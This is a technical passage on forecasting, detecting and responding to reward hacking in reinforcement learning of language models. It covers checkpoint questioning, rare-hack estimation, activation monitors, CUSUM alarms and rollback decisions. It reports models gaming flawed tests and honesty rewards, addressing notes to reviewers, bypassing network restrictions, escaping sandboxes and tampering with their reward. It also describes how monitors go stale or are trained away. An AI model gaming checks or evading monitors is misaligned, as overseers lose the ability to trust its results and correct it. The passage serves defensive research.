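Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. When the scorer accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average. The results differ because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Rewarding an answer to one problem makes it more likely on the others too, and training pushes it back down wherever the scorer rejects it. The effect disappeared when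 the researchers gave each problem its own parameters.

In a simplified version of their theory, a wrong answer gains on the correct one if the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. A shortcut that works on 30% of prompts could grow while the policy's pass rate is 20% and shrink once it reaches 40%. The experiment supports the general tendency better than this exact threshold. The 16.0% average depends heavily on one repetition that reached 56%, the median was about 11%, and larger learning rates made even the unshared wrong answers grow. Still, the experiment shows how one shortcut can grow while another with the same starting rate shrinks. Before a run, a developer should check both how many errors the scorer accepts and which of those errors the policy already makes on many different prompts.

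### Questioning each checkpoint about known hacks

Checkpoints from a training run provide evidence that is unavailable to a forecast made before the run starts. Beigi and colleagues tested whether a policy learns to explain hacks before it uses them often. They call this ability Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME).

They assembled a fixed set of programs that included known hacks, which pass the incomplete tests used for training but fail the complete ones. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a problem and one of these programs, without any test results, and asked three questions:

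1. Does the program solve the problem?
2. Would a limited set of tests accept it?
3. Is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass such tests and still fail the task?

Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each reply from 0 to 5. Because the programs never change, a change in the scores must come from the policy. In the main run, the three abilities passed a common threshold one after another:

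| Ability | Seen in replies | Seen in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Explaining the exploit | Step 103 | Step 96 |

For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combined the three replies into one number, the share of hacked programs for which all three scored at least 4. This joint score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate reached a sustained 25% near step 164. They chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the curves, not as an alarm fixed in advance, but they report the same order of events for nearby values.

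The name of the first ability is a little misleading, because the scoring guide rewards a clear and specific verdict on the program whether or not it is right. At step 40, the policy in its reasoning treated 82% of the hacked programs as correct solutions and acknowledged only 11% as wrong. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. So the policy began to give definite verdicts around step 27, but most of its early verdicts on hacks were mistaken.

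#### Forecasts from quiet checkpoints

A useful warning has to add something to the hack rate itself. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current hack rate and their joint score, and recorded the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Joint score | Hacking now: lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
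| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

In the lowest group, where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, checkpoints with a high score reached a hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30% of answers but had a low score reached only 25%.

However, the table does not hold the training step constant. A checkpoint from step 140 will tend to have both a higher score and more hacking ahead of it than one from step 60, even if the score adds no information beyond the step number. Among runs with the same recipe, the step number alone might predict hacking almost as well. A stricter test would compare checkpoints from the same step of different runs, including runs where hacking never develops.

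The activation probes have a different weakness, because they were built from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken hold. Nobody watching this run could have used them at step 22. The researchers recorded the policy's internal activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average for low-scoring replies from the average for high-scoring ones. This gave a direction for each ability, and the probe measures how far a checkpoint's activations point along it. The probes separated high from low scores well on held-out examples, with areas under the curve between 0.85 and 0.90. To use them for early warning, a developer would need directions from an earlier run, and Beigi and colleagues report no test of whether those work on a new one.

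#### Hacking that returns after a correction

At step 180, when about 40% of answers were hacks, the researchers copied the policy and continued training the copies under different rewards. With the complete tests as the reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the joint score stayed near 0.73. The score measures what the policy can explain, and whether the policy acts on it depends on the current reward, so a high score does not mean that hacking is imminent.

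After 80 steps of this correction, the researchers restored the flawed tests. Hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They connect the faster return with the persistent score, but a simpler explanation is that the corrected policy still hacked in 3% of its answers, far more than an untrained one would. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, words that started somewhat below and above that rate took over in 18 and 11 steps respectively, so the remaining hacks alone could produce a return in roughly 22 steps.

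Either way, temporarily repairing the scorer does not return the policy to its original state. Partial repairs were even less effective. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the third, which accounted for 49% to 61% of all answers 60 steps later. The policy's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did. This warning is shorter than in the original run but possibly more useful, because a developer who has just closed a loophole knows which similar ones to ask about.

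#### What the method requires

The questions need examples of hacks, and labelling these requires a trusted evaluator, in this case the complete tests. A developer who has such tests can also run them on every checkpoint. In this run, the score on the complete tests peaked near step 100, before the joint score passed 0.35. The questions therefore gave a warning 40 steps before hacking became frequent, but after quality had begun to fall. The developer might have needed some time to recognise the fall, because a curve is flat near its peak, so the two warnings could have come at about the same time. The questions are more attractive when the trusted evaluator is expensive, because it has to label the set of programs only once.

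The score is also hard to compare across models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finished training with the highest joint score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked in 48% of its answers, while the main 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 and hacked in 65%. A threshold set using one model could therefore be misleading for another.

### Estimating hacks too rare to sample

If a policy hacks once in 25,000 answers, a developer would have to generate about that many to see a single case. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure such rates with importance sampling, which means making a rare event more common, counting it, and then correcting the estimate for the increase. The researchers wrote the first few words of the policy's reasoning to lead it towards an exploit, then let it continue.

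For each problem, the estimated hack rate is the average over all attempts of

h × p(opening) / q(opening)

where h is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 if not, p is the probability that the policy itself would have written that opening, and q is the probability that the source of the openings writes it. Averaging over problems gives the estimate for a whole class of exploits.

Suppose the probability of writing each opening is 1 in 10 million for the policy and 1 in 1,000 for the source. Each hack is then weighted by the ratio of the two, 0.0001. If four in ten attempts end in a hack, the estimate is 0.00004, or one in 25,000. This takes only a handful of attempts, where it would otherwise take many thousands.

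The openings must lead to hacks and be text that the policy might plausibly write. To produce them, the researchers used reasoning interpolation, in which they trained a copy of the model on exploitative solutions without reasoning, then had it reason before answering. Because the training data contained no reasoning, the copy still reasoned much like the original, but towards exploits. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the copy led to hacks in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the policy was also far less likely to have written.

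#### Poor estimates, good ranking

In theory the estimator is right on average. In practice it was far too low early in training, as a comparison with ordinary sampling shows:

| Checkpoint (step) | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

According to EleutherAI, the early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The openings missed the policy's most likely routes to a hack, and the estimate was based on between one and ten successes with very different weights. Later estimates were closer but sometimes exceeded 1, which a probability cannot do. A developer therefore cannot use a tiny estimate as evidence that a run is safe.

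The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. For each type of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would ever exceed 10%. Across 16 cases, all those that later crossed 10% had steeper slopes than all those that did not, giving an area under the curve of 1.00. With Claude's openings, the area was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

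This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly measured whether the slopes could distinguish exploit training from other training. Only two negatives came from the same model as the six positives, and a random ranking would put those two below all six positives one time in 28.

The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to imitate exploitative solutions and tested it on other types of exploit, with a hint about the loophole in each problem. They chose imitation partly because its learning curve is much more predictable. According to an earlier EleutherAI post, *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Imitation tends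 to produce a steady early slope, whereas a policy that explores by itself may show no trend until it finds a rewarded hack by chance. The slope has not been tested as a warning sign in such a run.

### Whether exploit reasoning comes before hacking

EleutherAI also searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint (step) | Exploits found | Share with no such word |
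|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

Most early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, while most later ones looked deliberate. This pattern helps explain the low estimates, since openings that steer the policy towards deliberate cheating don't capture accidental exploits. The pattern also seems to contradict Beigi and colleagues, who found that the ability to explain an exploit appeared about 60 steps before hacking.

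The two findings conflict much less when compared at the same stage of training. Beigi and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the point where a quarter of answers hack, but individual hacks appeared long before that. In their example from step 40, the policy returns an object that compares as equal to anything, and its reasoning describes this as a proper way to match the target. The ability to explain exploits passed its threshold only at step 103. EleutherAI's checkpoint 15, with a hack rate of 0.45%, belongs to the same early stage. So in both experiments, explicit reasoning about exploits was uncommon early in training and became common as hacking increased.

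The two groups also measured different things. EleutherAI's search for three words misses reasoning that describes a trick without using any of them, as in the step-40 example. Beigi and colleagues showed the policy programs and asked about them, which tests whether it can explain an exploit but doesn't show whether it considered one while writing its own programs. About a third of the exploit explanations they obtained by questioning were absent from the policy's written reasoning. Monitors that read a policy's reasoning step by step have the same limitation, since they can't detect what the policy leaves out.

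The cause is still disputed. Beigi and colleagues treat the ability to reason about the tests as a cause of hacking, but a policy could also find a hack by chance, be rewarded for it, and learn to explain it afterwards. When the researchers removed the activation directions for all three abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. This suggests that the abilities support hacking once it is established, although the intervention also caused more ordinary failures. It cannot show how the first hacks arose. Questions about exploits are more useful to developers for predicting that rare hacks are about to spread than for finding the first ones.

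### A detector prepared on an earlier checkpoint

Detectors that read a model's internal activations usually learn from examples of the model misbehaving, which a developer does not have before the misbehaviour begins. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, avoided this by using another model's writing. Their method, Representational Effective Theory, compresses a model's activations into a small set of numbers that evolves predictably from one token to the next. They prepared the detector as follows:

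1. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 1,035 answers to programming problems, with reasoning. About half used an exploit, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter never mentioned one.
2. GPT-OSS-20B, which had not yet trained on the flawed tests, read these texts while the researchers recorded its activations at one layer.
3. A small network learned to turn the activations up to each token into 128 numbers.
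4. The researchers froze this network and applied it to the model after reinforcement learning.

The network trained on the sum

loss = error in predicting the next token's 128 numbers + 0.1 × error in labelling exploit passages

The hacking score is the first of the 128 numbers, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The answers that reject an exploit teach the network to distinguish using an exploit from mentioning it.

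Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 5 of 1,995 answers. After 360 training steps, a checker flagged 970. On 553 answers from the trained model, the frozen detector ranked hacking tokens above other tokens 99.5% of the time. When set to flag any answer with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7, it caught every hacked answer and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 answers contained passages about exploits. In one, the policy had chosen an exploit but stopped before writing any code.

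Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared a detector in advance, but they did not forecast an onset. They tested it when about half of all answers were hacks, not on the checkpoints in between, so its detection delay is unknown. Early in a run, when hacks are rare, false alarms would outnumber them. The 14 false alarms were roughly 5% of the honest answers. At that rate, if 1% of answers were hacks, 1,000 answers would produce 10 correct flags and about 50 false ones. A developer would have to watch for the share of flagged answers to rise above its level in the starting model.

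The test also favoured the detector in other ways. The prompt described three exploits and told the model not to use them, and Claude's texts depicted the same three. The researchers had read some of the trained model's answers before they wrote Claude's instructions. They studied one model and one training run, and they describe the flagging rule as exploratory. The result is good evidence that a detector can keep working after one modest update when the developer knows which hacks to expect, but the test did not cover unexpected hacks.

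#### Detectors that go stale

Other frozen detectors have held up less well. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple detectors on two open models, for properties such as harmful requests and personal information, and tested them after the models changed. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the area under the curve by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Detectors of personal information degraded most and detectors of refusals least.

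Detectors retrained on the updated model recovered most of their accuracy, so the information usually survived in the model but was represented differently. Realigning the new activations with the old ones requires no labels, and it repaired all 111 stale cases in which Duan tried it. None of these detectors tested for reward hacking and none of the updates used reinforcement learning, so the percentages may not apply to a training run. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a detector built at step 0 still works at step 500.

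Training against the detector can disable it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a direct penalty on the hacking score to the training objective, the model's activations changed so much that by step 720 the detector no longer flagged known hacks. When they instead used the score only to reduce the rewards of flagged answers, the detector still caught nearly all of the known hacks at that step.

They found this by having the later checkpoints read hacked answers saved from another run, and a developer can do the same with the synthetic texts. If the scores on the exploit passages have dropped, the detector needs realigning or retraining before anyone treats a lack of warnings as evidence that the policy isn't hacking. The check takes little compute because the policy only reads the texts, but it covers only hacks that someone has thought to write down.

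## Setting an alarm and responding to it

Most of a detector's flags can be false while hacks are rare, so an alarm has to depend on how many flags there are, not on any single one. Suppose a run produces 512 rollouts per step and 1% of them are hacks. A monitor, meaning any detector that labels single rollouts, catches 80% of the hacks and wrongly flags 2% of the honest rollouts. An average step then looks like this:

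| | Rollouts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Honest | 506.9 | 10.1 |
| Total | 512 | 14.2 |

About seven in ten flags are false. Without any hacks, the monitor would flag 10.2 rollouts per step on average (2% of 512), so the hacking has added four flags.

Four extra flags are hard to notice in one step. The standard deviation of the clean count is √(512 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 3.2, so the rise is only 1.3 standard deviations. An alarm set two standard deviations above the clean average, at 17 flags, would catch only about a quarter of the steps with 1% hacks and would go off about 18 times in a clean run of 600 steps. Over ten steps, the excess grows to 40 flags, but the standard deviation grows only to 10 because chance fluctuations partly cancel out. The rise is then about four standard deviations, which chance would rarely produce.

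This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are independent, but answers to the same prompt often share the feature that causes the error. If the 512 rollouts are eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and false flags within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times as large. The rise over ten steps is then only 2.6 standard deviations. Measuring the spread on steps known to be clean is safer than relying on the formula.

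The false-flag rate can also change as the policy's style changes. A rise from 2% to 2.8% would add the same four flags per step without any hacking. Reading some of the flagged rollouts distinguishes the two cases. If 29% of flags are real, a sample of ten flagged rollouts will include at least one hack 97% of the time, whereas it will include none if only the false-flag rate has risen.

### Adding up small excesses

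A ten-step average responds slowly to a hack that spreads in two steps and may miss one that spreads over a hundred. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, a standard method in industrial quality control, needs no fixed window. It keeps a running total of the flags above an allowance:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + flags at step t − 12)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance of 12 lies about midway between the clean average of 10.2 and the 14.2 expected when 1% of rollouts are hacks. In a clean run S tends to fall by almost two per step and keeps returning to zero. With 1% hacks it tends to rise by about two per step.

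In this invented series, hacking begins at step 6:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 11 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 18 |

With a threshold of 15, the alarm goes off at step 12, a detection delay of six steps, even though no single step reached two standard deviations above the clean level. The total, S, also gives a first estimate of the onset, because it was last at zero at step 5.

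A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The figures below come from a standard approximation and assume that the hack rate jumps from zero to the stated level:

| Threshold h | Clean steps per false alarm | Clean 600-step runs with a false alarm | Delay at 0.5% hacks | Delay at 1% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 99% | 14 steps | 5 steps |
| 15 | 650 | 60% | 24 steps | 7 steps |
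| 20 | 3,200 | 17% | 36 steps | 10 steps |

Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 makes false alarms about five times rarer and, at a hack rate of 1%, delays the alarm by only three more steps. If hacking spreads quickly, the threshold hardly matters. At a hack rate of 5%, S rises by about 18 per step, so it crosses any of these thresholds within a step or two.

The base rate matters for whole runs as well as for rollouts. Suppose a quarter of runs develop hacking, as did two of the eight models Khalifa and colleagues trained, and the alarm always catches them. Then only about 36% of the runs that trigger the alarm contain hacking at a threshold of 15, and about 66% at a threshold of 20.

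CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the clean level, because a small excess at every step adds up. If the monitor's real false-flag rate is 2.4% instead of 2%, a clean run produces 12.3 flags per step, and a threshold of 15 gives a false alarm about every 24 steps. Ten clean steps are too few to rule this out, because the standard error of the measured rate is 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for fifty steps. Before relying on a threshold, a developer should replay the test on logs of earlier healthy runs and count the alarms.

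### Stopping on falling evaluation scores

A reference score may arrive only every 20 steps or so, and it contains sampling noise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose a simple rule for acting on such scores. They designed it for shared computing clusters, where many training jobs compete for the same processors (GPUs). They mention CUSUM as an alternative, but prefer a rule whose threshold operators can easily interpret:

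1. After each evaluation, compare the job's score with its previous one. If it is lower, add one to the job's count of declines. Otherwise, reset the count to zero.
2. When the count reaches two, stop the job and keep its best checkpoint.
3. Let the cluster's usual scheduler assign the freed GPUs to other jobs.

An alternative design only lowered the priority of declining jobs. These jobs stayed in the system, and the average completion time was 2.2 times as long as with the underlying scheduler alone.

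Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop on simulated training jobs. In the main test, each workload had 200 jobs, 80% of which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a learned reward model. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising, apart from noise. EvalStop received the scores as input, but not labels showing which jobs were hacking.

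| Rule | Stopped jobs that were hacking | Hacking jobs stopped | Other jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop RLHF at 65% of planned length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last column as the error rate on healthy RLHF jobs. The fixed-length rule stops all of those jobs, so its rate should be 100%, but the column lists 64.5%. That figure makes sense only if the column also counts other kinds of fine-tuning, which the rule never stops. If EvalStop didn't stop them either, it stopped about 2.3% of healthy RLHF jobs (1.5/64.5), which is still low.

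Compared with the same scheduler without EvalStop, jobs finished 9.4% sooner on average. The share of GPU time that jobs spent training after their peak fell from 34.5% to 26.9%. The savings depended heavily on how often evaluations took place:

| Interval between evaluations (share of the run) | Planned computation saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% (standard) | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
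| 30% | 0.7% |

The rule needs two evaluations after the peak. If a job peaks at 65% of its length, evaluating every 15% leaves two, at 75% and 90%, while evaluating every 30% leaves only one. Requiring four declines in a row likewise stopped only two jobs because too few evaluations came after the peak.

More noise made EvalStop less accurate. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, it caught 88.9% of hacking jobs, and 91.3% of the jobs it stopped were hacking. At 0.12, these figures fell to 69.6% and 81.1%.

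The simulation was favourable to the alarm in two ways. First, the hacking jobs fell by 0.10 to 0.30 from their peak, which resembles the falls of 16 to 22 points in the science runs of Yang and colleagues but not the 3 to 5 points in their medical runs. Second, the healthy jobs never levelled off, whereas real ones often do. If true quality is flat and the noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of falling twice in a row. The chance that this happens at least once on a plateau is 52% over six evaluations and 77% over ten.

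Stopping a job on a plateau may lose little, since the job has stopped improving and the best checkpoint is saved. But two small declines on a plateau are poor evidence of hacking. A developer who wants to diagnose hacking as well as stop early should also require a minimum fall, such as two standard errors below the average score around the peak. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing validation is replaying the rule on real training records.

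### From cheap checks to a decision

No single check is cheap, sensitive and specific enough to stop a run by itself. A reasonable sequence starts with checks that can run all the time and ends with a person:

1. At every step, compute the number of monitor flags, the answer length, the share of answers with known suspicious phrases and any other inexpensive statistic. Run CUSUM on the most informative ones.
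2. Every 20 to 25 steps, compute the reference score on fixed held-out prompts.
3. If either check gives cause for suspicion, have a log-analysis agent search for a shortcut and date its onset.
4. Give a named person the curves, the agent's evidence and a sample of rollouts, and let that person decide what to do.

The first threshold can be low because a false alarm leads only to a search. With h = 10, a clean run of 600 steps would trigger about five searches. Wang and colleagues' agent needed five cents for a small run, so at that rate the searches would cost about 25 cents in total. If the agent wrongly confirmed one false alarm in five, about one per run would reach a person.

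The main reason to wait for suspicion before searching is therefore that the agent can be wrong, rather than the money saved. Its false-alarm rate is unknown, and it may make the same mistakes as the monitor, for example if both react to longer answers. A few searches at fixed times are still worthwhile, because the statistics cannot reveal a shortcut that doesn't affect them.

Wong and colleagues show that a monitor can become less reliable during training when its output feeds into the reward, so at least one measure should not be used in training at all.

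The results of the checks can conflict. These combinations suggest different decisions:

| Flags | Reference score | Log search | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Rising | No shortcut | Continue, and measure the false-flag rate again |
| Alarm | Rising | Shortcut | Save a checkpoint and repair the reward soon |
| Alarm | Falling | Shortcut | Pause and return to an earlier checkpoint |
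| Normal | Falling | No shortcut | Pause, and test the reference judge and the rubric |

It helps to write such a table before the run starts, because a team that has just used a week of computing time on a run has a motive to treat an alarm as noise.

### Pausing, going back, repairing and resuming

A pause is the easiest response to reverse. It keeps the shortcut from spreading while someone investigates, and the team can use the processors for another job in the meantime. The case for pausing is stronger when the rise is fast. If a shortcut spreads as fast as the "feel free" closing did in Wang and colleagues' medical run, a run that continues through a day of discussion could lose most of its usable training. For a slow rise, saving a checkpoint immediately and letting the run continue during the investigation may be enough.

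Returning to a checkpoint from before the onset removes what the policy has learned about the shortcut, along with everything useful it has learned since that checkpoint. The number of lost steps is the detection delay plus the gap between the onset and the last checkpoint before it. That gap averages about half the checkpoint interval, so with a delay of seven steps, a team loses about 32 steps if it saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and about 257 if it saves one every 500. Since estimates of the onset are uncertain, the checkpoint should come from before the earliest plausible onset.

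The main argument for going back to the last clean checkpoint, instead of correcting the current policy, is that hacking can return much faster after a correction than it first appeared, as it did in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues. Correcting the current policy may be better if the shortcut is still rare and the policy has improved a lot since that checkpoint.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that preceded this behaviour and changed the training environments (tasks together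 with their scoring) so that the model would not learn it again. The two patterns must therefore have taken hold within those three days. Both are visible in the model's text, so counting phrases at each training step might have helped to date them, though Anthropic does not state which signal it noticed first.

The team needs to repair the reward whichever checkpoint it chooses. A policy that resumes from step 300 with the same flawed scorer can find the shortcut again. The team can test a repair before resuming by rescoring saved rollouts. The new scorer should stop rewarding known hacks but still reward honest answers to the same prompts. If it also rejects many honest answers, it may hinder learning. This test takes little computation, but it covers only hacks already in the log.

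When resuming, a team can also change the training recipe, for example by using a different order of prompts or fewer answers per prompt, both of which affected the onset in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The CUSUM total has to restart from zero with a newly measured clean level, because the repair may change the policy's style. It makes sense to run reference checks more often for the first hundred steps, since a hack that returns within 20 steps could otherwise spread between two checks.

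Some runs are not worth resuming. Deng and colleagues measured the share of problems that policies solved without hacking before the onset, as if a developer had stopped each run there. The prompt orders chosen with their simulator nearly doubled the number of steps before the onset, but raised this share by only a relative 4.7%. Much of the benefit of training may therefore have come early, though the comparison involved eight orders of the same coding problems. When gains have already slowed this much, a developer loses little by keeping the last clean checkpoint and ending the run.

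Letting a run continue after reward hacking starts can do more harm than wasting computing power. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree in the cybersecurity tests. The experiment used a much higher concentration of flawed environments than an ordinary run would, so it does not show how much a small amount of hacking matters. It is still a reason to treat missing the onset as worse than pausing a run briefly.

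### Review at the scale of a large developer

Anthropic's disclosures also show how human review can become the bottleneck. The company has been building tools to monitor behaviour learned in reinforcement learning since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it detected only late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. But a person had to decide on each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It wrote that reward hacks and configuration errors "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

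Deng and colleagues cite this statement as evidence that review and repair can remain a bottleneck after detection succeeds. If a monitor flags 30 environments a week and reviewers can handle 25, 40 will be waiting after eight weeks. A more sensitive alarm would only lengthen the queue. A team should therefore choose its thresholds with its reviewing capacity in mind, and may gain more from faster repairs than from a better detector.

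In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. Reviewers can easily make this mistake when most flags are false. One safeguard is to require them to record what makes a flagged rollout legitimate, and to have a second person check a sample of the dismissals.

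Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes how the company screened reinforcement learning episodes for hacking and related behaviour. Experts also read hundreds of transcripts as part of the wider assessment. Some environments in which the model operated a computer had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials. Related hacking then appeared in environments held out from training, which showed that the problem had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. Anthropic checked every computer-use environment and removed the affected ones from future runs, which helps later models more than the one already trained. According to the card, the model successfully cheats in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

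Some hacks are too rare for the flag counts described above to detect. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used summarising tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model tried to bypass network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, in some cases downloading data that let it take a shortcut on the task. At 512 rollouts per step, 0.05% is about one attempt every four steps, which would hardly change the total number of flags. In 300,000 transcripts, there would be about 150 attempts, but a monitor with a 2% false-flag rate would wrongly flag about 6,000 honest episodes. Finding such cases requires either a much more specific check, such as a record of unexpected network connections, or a second review of everything the first monitor flags.

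These rates include only what the reviews found. In a revised risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to defeat the training monitors, had covered one key component and not the full system. In a later assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the misalignment was, and that reward hacking becomes harder to monitor and reduce as models advance.
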